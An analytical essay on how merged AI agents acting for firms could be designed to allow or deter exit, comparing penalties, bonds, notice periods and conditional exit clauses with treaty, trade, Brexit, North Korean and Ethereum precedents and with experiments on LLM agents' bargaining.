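- Nevis can leave its federation with Saint Kitts if two thirds of its voters agree. In a 1998 referendum 62% did, and the federation survived. Nevis holds only three of the eleven seats in the federal parliament, so the right may also give politicians from the larger island a reason to look after it.
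- Article 50 of the European Union's treaty sets no penalty, and Huysmans and Crombez regard Britain's departure as inefficient. They suggest that the treaty could have required several more years of budget payments, or repayment of the union's administrative costs.

None of the historical cases shows what an exit penalty would do. The Yugoslav comparison is suggestive but weak, because the earlier republics left during a much wider collapse. Czechoslovakia and the union of Norway and Sweden also ended peacefully without an exit clause, as Huysmans and Crombez acknowledge. The British case depends on their judgement that leaving was a mistake, and a penalty might not have changed the vote.

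### Could side payments replace penalties?

A reader of Huysmans and Crombez's summary of the study objected that exit penalties are unnecessary. The reader argued that members could pay each other to stay or leave, like the spouses in Becker, Landes and Michael's argument about divorce, so the union would end only when they were better off apart overall. Huysmans and Crombez accept this where bargaining is easy, but cite the many wars over secession as evidence that bargaining is often difficult.

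The objection is stronger for AI agents because they might bargain more easily than governments. But the prospect of such payments still discourages investments like the dredged channel.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 and gave it no value to anyone else. In one version the buyer could buy only by exercising a $15,000 option. In another the buyer could let the option lapse and make its own offer.

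| After the seller's decision to adapt | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer names any price | 41.5% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy only at $15,000 | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment with the same structure. Among the AI agents, the option protected the seller only when the buyer couldn't bargain around it. When Yao and colleagues told buyers that the seller had already adapted the product, the buyers offered at most $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change whether sellers adapted. In the human experiment, even an option that the buyer could bargain around raised investment, perhaps because people treated the agreed price as a standard of fairness.

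The agents met only once, and the experiment varied the contract terms but not the cost of breaking them. Still, the dredged channel is the same kind of investment, since it mainly benefits the partner. If the shipping company can threaten to leave and then persuade the port operator to waive the penalty, the port operator should expect that threat after it dredges. A bond protects the port operator better if the companies can't release the money by agreement, but this also stops them from cancelling a penalty that both now consider a mistake.

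### How penalties change the division inside

A penalty also affects bargaining between members who never leave. With a δ of 0.9, a penalty of 10 is equivalent to losing 1 a year. A shipping company that would earn 1 a year alone will therefore accept almost nothing inside the merger. This is also why a weaker side is reluctant to join when leaving is costly.

A penalty can strengthen a bargainer if it applies to giving way instead of leaving. In a 1996 model by the economist Abhinay Muthoo, two parties dividing a fixed sum each commit to a demand, and a party that later accepts less incurs a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The party with the higher penalty for backing down gets the larger share. For example, if the penalty per unit conceded is 3 for one party and 1 for the other, the first gets two thirds of the sum and the second gets one third.

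A shipping company would strengthen its bargaining position by posting a bond with an outsider that it forfeits if it ever accepts less than half the merger's earnings. Posting the same bond against leaving would weaken its position, because when leaving is expensive for only one member, its partner can use that to renegotiate the shares. Equal penalties don't solve this problem, since a sum that is trivial to a large firm can keep a small one from leaving.

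### When the prize is larger than any bond

Bonds can be too small to prevent an exit. In an example from Forethought, an American and a Chinese side each have 10 units today, and the winner of a race between them could take 10,000 units or keep to an even split. The winner would gain 5,000 units by leaving, so only a penalty of about that size would keep it in. Even if both sides post everything they own as bonds, the winner would lose only 10 units by leaving.

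The sides could add to the bond as they grow, but they can only deposit resources they already have, and the winner's incentive to leave depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose each side deposits half of its resources as it acquires them, and one reaches 1,000 units and becomes certain of winning. Leaving would lose it the 500 units it deposited and gain it 5,000, so it leaves. The bond's holder also has to keep the deposit out of reach of a side that will soon control almost everything.

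Bonds are more useful when the stakes are closer to what members already own. In Forethought's milder example, the winner would hold 100 units alone and 62.5 under an even split, so a penalty of 37.5 is enough. A merger of shipping and port firms is probably closer to this case, because neither firm expects to become five hundred times richer by leaving.

### What AI agents do with enforceable contracts

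Wyse and colleagues compared promises with binding contracts in a board game played by copies of GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models. The contract, written in code, named squares on which one player would spend a chip on the other's move. A player that no longer had the promised chip scored zero for the whole game. The higher joint score under this contract was therefore achieved under the harshest penalty the game allowed.

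The gain went mostly to the weaker player. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the dependent player's average score rose by 68%, while the independent player's score didn't change significantly. The contract had little effect on promises it didn't cover. Agents broke 29% of those, only slightly fewer than when they had no contract.

Another version comes closer to a bond. The players agreed to give each other up to 20 points on reaching the goal, so a player that blocked its partner at the last step also lost the points the partner had promised. Where one player controlled the squares next to the goal, its rate of broken promises fell from 30% to 21%. The joint score rose only from 0.77 to 0.78 of the maximum. Rewarding agents for helping each other seems to have worked less well than transferring the resources directly, though the differences were small.

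Agents can also set penalties for themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let six language models agree on payments that depended on what each did in four games of the prisoner's dilemma type. All the models defected when they played once without a mechanism to support cooperation. Contracts like these and mediation, in which a neutral third party acts for the players who choose it, produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gives a payoff of 3 and mutual cooperation gives 2, so an agreement that any defector pays its partner slightly more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payment would have to exceed 2.

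Ng and Shen (2026) used a fixed penalty instead in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods, and in one of eight conditions they could sign contracts that made a defaulter pay its victim 6, twice the value of a traded unit. As hostile agents joined the market, mediation held up best of all the mechanisms. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a game with a true bond, in which each side posts a deposit of 2 before choosing whether to cooperate and loses it by defecting. None of these designs raises the penalty for breach step by step, so they can't show whether agents start keeping their word at the penalty the formula predicts. Wyse and colleagues list penalties for defection as a topic for future study.

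### Where automatic enforcement fails

A smart contract executes automatically, so a bond it holds needs no court or trusted banker. In the board game, the program controlled every chip, so no player could withhold one. A smart contract could control computing credits or money in the same way, but it can't bring back a ship. It can make the shipping company forfeit a deposit only if it receives a report that the ships have gone, and whoever supplies that report can lie or make a mistake.

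Proving the program correct doesn't remove this dependence. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for agreements that AI agents cannot break, gives the example of a payment ledger whose guarantee still depends on the software reserving funds properly and the payment service respecting its limits. It recommends that the parties record every such assumption before signing, who is responsible for it, and what happens if it fails. A mismatch between payment instructions and the service's statements might then trigger a refund from reserved funds. In a merger, someone would also have to provide those funds.

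The people who run the system can also exploit it. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues point to blockchains, the shared ledgers on which most smart contracts run, where whoever decides the order of transactions can profit by placing its own ahead of others. If a member's notice of exit becomes visible before it takes effect, an outsider could sell the merger's assets first. The paper also lists privacy and strategic behaviour by mediators and users among the limits of existing commitment devices.

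Code applies its rule even in situations its programmers never imagined. In the board game, a player that ran out of chips by mistake scored zero, as did one that spent them to cheat. Wyse and colleagues expect coded contracts to do worse in volatile settings, where nobody can foresee every outcome. If a storm closes the port for a year and the shipping company sails elsewhere to survive, a program that checks only for departure still takes the company's bond.

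## Notice periods and delayed exit

A *notice period* is the time between a member's announcement that it will leave and its release. It requires no bond, and a member with a good reason to leave loses only time. Meanwhile the merged agent keeps running the ships and the berths, and the port operator can look for other customers before it loses its current one. Notice therefore works against surprise, which gave the shipping company its payoff of 5.

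### How much surprise notice has to remove

Suppose the shipping company has to announce its departure in advance. Until its release it gets R = 3 a year, the same as if it stayed, so the waiting alone doesn't deter it. At release it gains a one-time lead, L, which is whatever it can still win by acting before its partner has adjusted, and it gets P = 1 a year from then on. Leaving is better than staying only if

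L + P/(1 − δ) > R/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

L > (R − P)/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.3 the right-hand side is 2/0.7, or about 2.86. A company that leaves without warning gets 5 in its first year, which is 4 more than the 1 it gets in an ordinary year alone. Notice has to cut that lead of 4 by more than a quarter to keep the company from leaving.

| Discount factor δ | Largest lead at which the member stays | Cut needed in a surprise lead of 4 |
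|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4 | none |

A notice period can therefore work even if it is shorter than the time the partner needs to find a replacement. If the port operator needs twelve months to replace its customer, and the lead shrinks at a constant rate during the search, about three and a half months' notice is enough at δ = 0.3.

Notice does less to deter exit when the gains from leaving don't depend on surprise. If the shipping company takes the merged agent's knowledge with it and so earns 2 a year afterwards, its surprise lead is 3 and the largest safe lead is only 1.43, so notice has to remove more than half of the surprise lead. A company that could earn 4 a year alone will leave however long the notice period is. So will the winner in Forethought's race between two powers, unless the other side can catch up before the release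 date.

Outsiders benefit from notice too. When the fuel supplier saw a 10% chance each year of a sudden break-up, it expected to earn only about 5.9 from a tank that cost 7, so it asked for a higher price. If there is instead a 10% chance each year that a member gives two years' notice, the supplier expects to earn about 7.1 and builds the tank at the original price. With one year's notice, it would expect about 6.5, which is still less than the tank costs.

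### Before the announcement and after it

The calculation assumes that a member starts preparing to leave when it announces its exit, but the member can start earlier. Suppose the shipping company secretly spends a year training a new delegate and negotiating with other ports, and the port operator would need a year to match those preparations. Three months' notice would still give the company a nine-month lead (3 quarters), so at δ = 0.3 it would leave the merger.

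A merger makes this kind of secrecy harder, because the merged agent runs the company's ships and would notice bookings moving elsewhere. But if the company has kept a copy of its old delegate for protection, it can also use that copy to plan its departure in secret.

Once everyone knows the end date, cooperation may break down before it arrives. Two separate delegates that cooperate only because each fears later punishment have no reason to cooperate in the last period. Each can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Members of a merged agent can't defect with the assets, which the agent still controls, but they can withhold whatever they contribute by choice. The port operator won't spend 4 on a channel that earns 1 a year if its partner will be gone in two years, and the shipping company will stop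 sharing its plans.

If cooperation collapsed completely during two years' notice, each firm would lose 2 a year, worth 3.8 today at a δ of 0.9. This loss would discourage the shipping company from leaving, much as a penalty would, but the port operator would lose just as much without having chosen the departure. A longer notice period can therefore make a departure worse for the member left behind.

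### North Korea's two notices

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article X lets a state withdraw if it decides that events have jeopardised its supreme interests, on three months' notice to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, explain that the three months were meant to give the Council time to deal with any withdrawal that might threaten peace. American and Soviet negotiators took most of the clause from the 1963 test ban treaty and added the requirement to notify the Council. Brazil objected that this requirement would limit the right to leave, and the Soviet representative agreed that it would.

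North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of sites that North Korea had refused to open. According to a United Nations account, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May, two thirds of the way through the notice period, the Council voted only to invite North Korea to comply. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

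The talks continued, and in October 1994 the two countries signed an agreement. North Korea would freeze its reactors and stay in the treaty, and in return, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an international consortium would supply two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. North Korea would also get fuel oil until they were ready. In 2003 RFE/RL described the notice to withdraw as part of a pattern of brinkmanship that had won these concessions. That may be too simple, since North Korea was also refusing inspections and the United States was preparing for a possible attack on its reactor site. Still, North Korea gave notice, came within a day of leaving, and ended up with a better deal than it had before.

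In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme, and the fuel shipments stopped. In December North Korea cut the agency's seals, obstructed its cameras and ordered its inspectors out, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). On 10 January 2003 it declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal" (Atomic Archive, *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*). It argued that it had to give only one more day of notice because it had served the rest in 1993.

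North Korea had made the preparations that mattered before the announcement. It had some 8,000 spent fuel rods that could yield plutonium for weapons within months, and nobody was monitoring them any more. The other states still had three months, counting from January, but did little with them. The Council received the agency's report on 19 February and passed it to a group of experts. China and Russia blocked a statement, and 10 April passed without one. Notice gives the others time to respond, but they still have to agree on a response. A merger with several members could decide in advance what happens when one gives notice. For the treaty, a panel of former ministers and presidents proposed that any notice of withdrawal should prompt an immediate check on whether the departing state had complied, which would also help expose secret preparation.

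Nobody settled whether North Korea had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the general view is that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003. But Japan said that month that North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009.

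The wording of the clause added to the confusion. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, pointed out that it reads as a promise to give three months' notice, not as a condition of a valid exit. A state that breaks the promise may therefore still have left, though in theory it would owe reparation to any state that could show harm. A notice clause in a merger would have the same weakness if a member could take its ships and argue about the breach later.

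Notice would also be worthless if a merger accepted North Korea's way of counting. A member could give notice, withdraw it on the last day, and from then on be one day from release, with its surprise lead back at 4. The agreement needs to state that time served under a withdrawn notice does not count and that a new notice starts the full period again.

### Changing one's mind

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union sets a longer timetable. A member that gives notice leaves when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is none, after two years. The other governments can extend this period only by unanimous decision and with the leaver's consent. Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017, so by default it would have left on 29 March 2019. Until it left, it kept the rights and obligations of a member, except that it could not take part in the other governments' discussions and decisions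 about its departure. The same exception would suit a merged agent, which could keep running the leaver's ships without showing the leaver the other partner's plans for the separation.

The article doesn't mention whether a member may revoke its notice. When Scottish, British and European parliamentarians took the question to court, the other governments and the European Commission argued that a member should need the others' unanimous consent to do so. Otherwise, they argued, a member could revoke its notice just before the two years ran out and then give a new one, which would let it negotiate without any time limit. It could also threaten to revoke its notice to get better terms.

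In *Case C‑621/18* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the consent requirement because it could force a state out against its will. The court held that a member state may revoke its notice alone, in writing, at any time before it leaves. The revocation must be unequivocal and unconditional, and it ends the withdrawal procedure and keeps the state in on unchanged terms. This rules out North Korea's stored notice, since a state that changed its mind again would have to start a new procedure, but it does not obviously stop a state from doing so the next day. Britain never tested the point and left in January 2020, after several extensions.

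If members can freely revoke their notice, the port operator can't tell a real departure from a bluff until the last day, so it may turn away new customers or sign them up needlessly. If they can't revoke it at all, a member that learns it has made a mistake has to leave anyway.

A third possibility is to let the cost of revoking rise as the release date approaches. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) models commitments of this kind. Two players announce what they intend to do at a fixed deadline. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs more the later it is made, and near the deadline no change is worth its cost. Payoffs depend only on the final choices, less the cost of any changes. Announcements therefore bind the players very little at first and completely near the deadline.

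One of their examples has an established firm and a newcomer. If the newcomer enters and the established firm fights, the established firm gets 2 and the newcomer gets −10. If the established firm gives way instead, it gets 5 and the newcomer gets 3. If the newcomer stays out, the newcomer gets 0, and the established firm gets 10 if it is prepared to fight or 12 if it isn't. The deadline is at time 20, and a change made at time t costs t.

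Until time 10, the newcomer would pay to escape a fight, since escaping saves it 10. The established firm would pay to start a fight only until time 5, since driving the newcomer out raises its payoff from 5 to 10. So just before time 5, the established firm would still start a fight, and the newcomer would then retreat. The newcomer foresees this and never enters, so the established firm gets 12 without preparing to fight. The result depends on which player's position would become binding first, even though neither player ever changes its announcement.

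A merger could apply the same idea to notice. Suppose the shipping company would lose 3 by leaving, and revoking its notice costs 0.5 for each month since it gave notice. It would still revoke in the fifth month, at a cost of 2.5, but not in the seventh, at a cost of 3.5. From then on the port operator knows the departure is real and can safely sign new customers. A company that was bluffing has to revoke before then, and it pays more the longer it waits.

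Rising switching costs don't remove brinkmanship altogether, however. In another of Caruana and Einav's examples, one player has an action that is better for it whatever the second player does. If it announced that action at once, the second player's best reply would leave it with a payoff of only 1. It therefore announces its worse action, to which the second player's best reply is the one the first player wants. Once switching would cost the second player too much, the first player pays 7 to switch to its better action, which brings it 13, for a net payoff of 6.

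A member could similarly keep its notice in force until its partner made a concession it couldn't take back, then pay to revoke the notice. The European court's requirement of unchanged terms would prevent this if the concession lapsed along with the notice.

The model assumes that both players know each other's payoffs, but a bluffing member would try to hide its own. With more than two players, the outcome can also depend on whose turn comes next, so the model gives less guidance for a merger with many members.

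### A wait that the leaver cannot skip

The Ethereum blockchain's software delays exit without relying on the leaver's promise. Participants called validators each lock up some of the blockchain's currency, ether (ETH), and vote on which transactions to record. The software destroys part of a validator's deposit if the validator signs contradictory votes. A validator that asks to leave goes through a three-stage wait, and the software sets both the date on which it stops voting and the date from which it can withdraw its money.

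| Stage | How long it takes | Validator's position |
|---|---|---|
| Exit queue | 5 hours 44 minutes in June 2026; about 45 days at an earlier record | Still votes, earns rewards and can lose its deposit |
| Fixed delay | About 27 hours | No longer votes, but can still lose its deposit |
| Payout | Up to about 10 days; 7.7 days in June 2026 | Can no longer lose its deposit for contradictory votes |

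The June figures come from *Ethereum Validator Queue*, and the record from Figment's *Ethereum’s Exit Queue Hits Record High*. How long a validator waits to leave depends on how many others are leaving. According to beaconcha.in's *Understanding validator queues*, the queue lets through 256 ETH every 6.4 minutes, or 57,600 ETH a day. Validators had locked up 39.3 million ETH in June 2026. One validator leaving alone would be out within hours, but if a third of the total left together, the exit would take about 227 days. According to *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* (2025), the limit is meant to keep the deposits that secure each transaction from shrinking too quickly.

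A merger with many members could adopt the same rule, so that one member could leave quickly while a mass departure would be slow. But this queue favours whoever joins it first, and a rumour of trouble could make members give notice just to hold a place.

Unlike ordinary notice, the fixed delay keeps a leaver punishable after it has stopped taking part, so a validator can't cheat in its last vote and leave before anyone reports it. To do the same, a merger would have to hold back some of the leaver's assets for as long as it takes to discover misconduct. Twenty-seven hours may be enough to detect two contradictory votes, which anyone can compare, but a port operator might need a year to find out that its former partner had misused its customers' contracts.

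France proposed something similar for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2004. States that left would remain responsible for violations committed as members, and would return the nuclear materials and equipment acquired from others. As Bunn and Rhinelander note, it is unclear what North Korea would have had to return, since its reactor followed a published British design and most of its uranium probably came from its own mines. Ethereum can enforce its delay because it already holds the deposit, which a validator would leave behind if it switched off its computer.

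### How long is long enough

A notice period of three months suited diplomats, and one of two years suited governments separating decades of shared law. The notice condition does not set a fixed duration. It depends only on the lead that remains at release, so notice should last as long as the partners need to respond.

When AI agents are involved, the time a partner needs to respond to an exit may vary widely from one response to another. A delegate might rewrite a berth schedule in seconds, but managers at the port operator's new customers may take months to approve a contract, and no agent can dredge a channel overnight. The notice period should be long enough for the slowest response that the partner can't do without.

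A long notice period can also favour a fast leaver, because the leaver stays inside while it prepares. Suppose that in each month of notice the port operator can cut the lead by 0.3, but the shipping company's new delegate can add 0.4 by studying the merged operation. Three months' notice then raises the lead from 4 to 4.3. The members would do better to cut off the leaver's access to new information on the day it gives notice, or to choose a much shorter period.

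Ethereum's delays also depend partly on its slowest participants. The network adds to its record every few seconds, but a computer that has been disconnected for days must be able to rejoin and tell the true record from one forged by validators that have since left and have nothing more to lose. One of the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the public documents that suggest changes to the system, would allow faster exits by reducing the safe time offline from about two weeks to about one.

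Members could agree to tie exit to an event instead of a date. The port operator might have to release the shipping company once its own new delegate had run the berths successfully for a week, with an upper limit of a year so that the operator couldn't stall. The event could come within days if only the agents have to adapt, but if the firms' directors must approve each new contract, it will depend on when they meet. Directors who want a shorter period would have to let their delegates sign replacement contracts before anyone at the firm had reviewed them.

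## Exit allowed only under stated conditions

Under *contingent exit*, a member may leave only if a condition that the members named in advance turns out to hold. This differs from the port operator's release of the shipping company, which depends on its new delegate running the berths for a week. That event determines when a member can leave, not whether it can.

If members can leave a merger only under stated conditions, partners and rivals need to worry only about those conditions. The fuel supplier decided against building its tank, which costs 7, when the merger had a 10% chance of breaking up each year. If members can leave only after an event that has a 2% chance of happening each year, the supplier expects to earn about 9, so it builds the tank.

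Limiting exit to stated conditions helps threats even more, because members are easiest to lure away during a price war. If the list of conditions leaves out price wars, a competing port can't expect to make a member leave by starting one. The members do have to write the list with that competitor in mind. For example, they might let a member leave after two years of heavy losses to insure it against bad luck, but the competing port could cause those losses by keeping up a price war for two years.

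### When another member breaks the terms

Allowing members to exit after another member's breach reduces credibility the least. A member that means to keep the terms gives up nothing by granting its partners this right, and a rival can exploit the right only by getting a member to break the terms.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a clean example, in which players submit programs that read each other's code. It shows that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used here, each then gets 3. A player that submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The option to defect therefore matters only against a player that hasn't made the same promise.

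Tennenholtz extended the result to any game with any number of players. If any player deviates, the other players' programs respond with the combination of moves that holds that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. These programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least that much.

An exit clause can avoid circularity by depending on a settled fact, such as whether a firm has taken ships out of the merged agent's control. If each firm may instead leave once the other is leaving, both can stay or both can go, and if both go, each can use the other as its excuse. Promises that depend on each other's actions can fit more than one outcome, or none. If two players each promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that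 each advertise a price $50 below the other's, where no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. They avoided these problems by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, which is fixed, and not on the action that follows from it.

Identical text is easy to check, but a trivial difference in wording can end cooperation, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out. No general procedure can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged Tennenholtz's solution fragile and unlikely to arise in practice, and proposed a more robust program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* also describes an alternative, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem in mathematical logic shows that two FairBots can both find such a proof, so they don't wait for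 each other forever.

A merger requires much less than this. The shipping company only has to establish whether the port operator has done one of the things on the list, such as secretly retraining the merged agent, and doesn't have to predict everything the operator might do.

Members can still abuse the clause. If both are losing money in a price war, the port operator can commit a small breach so that the shipping company can leave, which in effect lets them rewrite the deal together. A member that wants to leave can also break the terms and wait for its partner to end the merger. So only the injured member should gain the right to leave, and the one that broke the terms should forfeit something, such as a bond.

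### After an outside shock

If a storm closes the port for a year, no one has breached the agreement, but a merger that kept the ships there might ruin the shipping company. The same problem arises in trade agreements when imports suddenly threaten an industry. Most trade agreements therefore contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend its obligations without breaking or ending the agreement.

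Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each period, pressure from firms at home raises or lowers B, what a government would gain by cheating once. Each government knows its own current pressure but not the other's, and neither can foresee future pressure. Without an escape clause, cooperation lasts only if the governments are patient enough to resist the largest temptation that could ever arise. In the notation used here, that requires

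δ > B/(B + R − P)

for the largest possible B. When B is always 2, as in the basic example, the threshold is the familiar 0.5. If a disaster could raise B to 9, it becomes 0.82, even if the disaster is rare.

Suppose a clause now lets a member suspend cooperation for one period, pay a charge k, and return without punishment. Let K be the charge at which a member is indifferent between paying to return and quitting for good. A member cooperates if B is below k. If B exceeds k, it pays and suspends, provided that k is no more than K. If both B and k exceed K, it quits. If the merger is worth 2 a year more than separation and δ is 0.75, the future gains from staying are worth 0.75 × 2/0.25 = 6. K is therefore about 6, ignoring members' losses from the suspensions themselves.

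| Charge k | Ordinary year, B = 1 | Bad year, B = 4 | Disaster, B = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | suspends | suspends | suspends |
| 3 | stays | suspends | suspends |
| 7 | stays | stays | quits for good |

If the charge is too low, members suspend all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they never use the clause, and the first disaster ends the merger. At a charge of 3, suspending isn't worthwhile for ordinary temptations, and the merger survives the disaster.

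Because of the charge, no judge has to establish how bad the storm was, since a member with a small problem won't pay 3 to escape it. In the model, the international institution only confirms that the member has paid, and members pay because they want the others to welcome them back. Rosendorff and Milner add that the clause makes an agreement easier to reach, since governments haggle less over terms that they can sometimes escape.

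However, a member's willingness to pay the charge depends on the size of the temptation to leave, not its cause. A shipping company with a lucrative offer from another port will pay as readily as one facing a storm if B is the same for both. The model also assumes identical members. A member that can absorb shocks easily would want a higher charge than one that can't, so the two would have to bargain over it.

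Trade history supports the claim that members choose the way out with the smallest penalty. Under the main trade agreement in force until 1995, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970 on, they used antidumping duties, which apply to imports priced unfairly low, over 2,000 times. Because these duties respond to alleged wrongdoing by the exporter, the importing country owes nothing. The World Trade Organization (WTO) then reduced the penalty for using the escape clause by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of a measure. Even so, Bown (2002) reports only 20 uses in the WTO's first five years, against 333 antidumping measures in 1995–97 alone.

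An antidumping complaint closely resembles a claim that a partner has broken the terms. If members must pay 3 to leave a merger after a storm but nothing to leave after a breach, a member that has been hit by a storm, or has a better offer, will look for a breach to allege. The breach clause does little harm to the merger's credibility only while somebody checks such accusations strictly.

Trade agreements also reduce the need for checking. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, model a system in which governments set tariffs freely up to an agreed cap and must prove their circumstances only to exceed it. A merger could let the shipping company redeploy a tenth of its fleet without giving reasons and require proof for anything more. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, find that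 when governments have private information about the political pressure on them, barring a country from reusing the escape clause for a while can make all the governments better off. A party that can use the clause only occasionally has reason to save it for a real emergency.

### When the merged agent departs from its agreed goals

A member may also want to leave because the merged agent no longer gives its interests the agreed weight. Sometimes the cause is easy to observe, such as a change of model. Some processors have a sealed area that can prove to outsiders which program is running inside it, and *Conditional Recall* describes how this lets users confirm that an AI model is the one they expect. A clause could let a member leave if the model running the ships and berths isn't the one both firms approved. The proof is good but not perfect, because researchers have found ways to attack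 the sealed area, for instance by timing how the processor uses its memory.

The harder case is an agent that nobody has altered but that treats a member badly in situations its builders didn't foresee. Inspecting its internals may not help. Leskelä observes that a snapshot of a salamander's brain would not let anyone predict its next action, and that scientists mostly don't understand even a worm with 302 neurons. A judge would have to rely largely on the agent's history and behaviour.

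Suppose the members agreed on equal weights. Once a year they give the merged agent 100 simulated disputes in which both ships would lose equally by waiting, and count how often it favours the shipping company. A fair agent does so about 50 times. If the port operator may leave when the count reaches 61, a fair agent will reach that count by chance in under 2% of years, and an agent that favours the shipping company 70% of the time will reach it in about 98%.

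If the port operator may leave at a threshold count of 55, a fair agent fails in about 18% of years, so an operator that wants to leave for other reasons has an 87% chance of a false release within ten years. At a threshold of 61, the chance is 16%. The disputes must also resemble real ones closely enough that the agent treats them the same way, and neither firm should write them alone.

### With the others' consent

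Exit by consent requires no evidence or judge, and it removes the partners' fear of being left against their will. But it does not help a member whose partner is exploiting it, because that partner will refuse. A partner can also demand payment for its consent. If leaving would gain the shipping company 10 and cost the port operator 3, together they gain by separating, but the operator can hold out for any payment up to 10. With five members, each of the other four can hold out this way.

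Requiring members' consent to exit does little to reassure rivals, since all the members may want to stop fighting a price war at the same moment. It can also make the merger brittle. Members of Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands, had to negotiate any change with all the others. Rosendorff and Milner write that the system tolerated such changes less and less as monetary union approached, and they link this rigidity to Britain and Italy leaving in 1992.

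### Vague conditions and doubtful claims

Except where consent is enough, a condition for exit needs an event that parties other than the claimant can observe, a judge to decide whether it has happened, and a rule for cases where the judge can't tell. If any of these is missing, the claimant in effect decides for itself whether the condition is met, and so can leave at any time.

The postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates let a country devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", but even economists couldn't agree on what that meant. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries often appealed to the phrase and that this limited effective cooperation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty went further and let each state judge for itself whether it had grounds to withdraw. A merger that allows exit after "a serious change in circumstances" would have the same weakness. Allowing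 exit when the harbour log shows no arrivals for thirty days would avoid it, but would not cover a disaster that left the port open and the ships unable to sail.

A strict judge can interpret even a broad condition narrowly. WTO members may break trade rules for certain public purposes, such as protecting health. Rangel reports in *WTO General Exceptions*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, that only two of 48 attempts to use these exceptions have succeeded. Public Citizen regards this as a fault, and some of the 46 failed attempts may well have deserved to succeed.

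Many claimed grounds for exit are partly true. The shipping company might leave after a damaging storm, in the same month that another port offered it better terms. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) proposes that an exception should cover a measure whose primary objective is permitted. For a merger, the equivalent test would be whether the company would have left without the offer. The company's account is poor evidence, but its delegate's records might show whether it was already negotiating before the storm.

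Members can reduce the number of false claims by making them risky. If a member would gain G from a false release and has a probability f of getting it, it will try whenever trying is free. Suppose it loses a deposit when the judge rejects the claim. The deposit deters a false claim if it is larger than

f × G/(1 − f).

With G = 10 and f = 0.1, a deposit slightly above 1.1 is enough. If the judge believes nine in ten honest claims, an honest claimant has only a one in ten chance of losing that deposit. At f = 0.5 the deposit has to exceed 10, which might deter a member in real trouble from claiming.

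### What a corruptible judge costs

A deposit, like any other bond, is too small to deter the winner in Forethought's race between two powers, where an even split is worth 5,000 units to each side and the gamble 100. Suppose the powers merge their delegates on an even split, exit requires a judge's approval, and whichever side turns out to be able to win everything gets a false release with probability f. Each side then has a 1 − f chance of keeping the split and a chance f of being back in the gamble. With logarithmic utility, the merger is worth

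5,000^(1−f) × 100^f

units to each side.

| Chance of a false release | Value of the merger to each side |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 |
| 1% | about 4,810 |
| 10% | about 3,400 |
| 50% | 707 |
| 100% | 100 |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in f, the chance of a false release, removes about a third of the remaining value. But in Forethought's milder example, a 10% chance of a false release lowers the value only from 62.5 to 61.9, so members with ordinary stakes can tolerate an imperfect judge.

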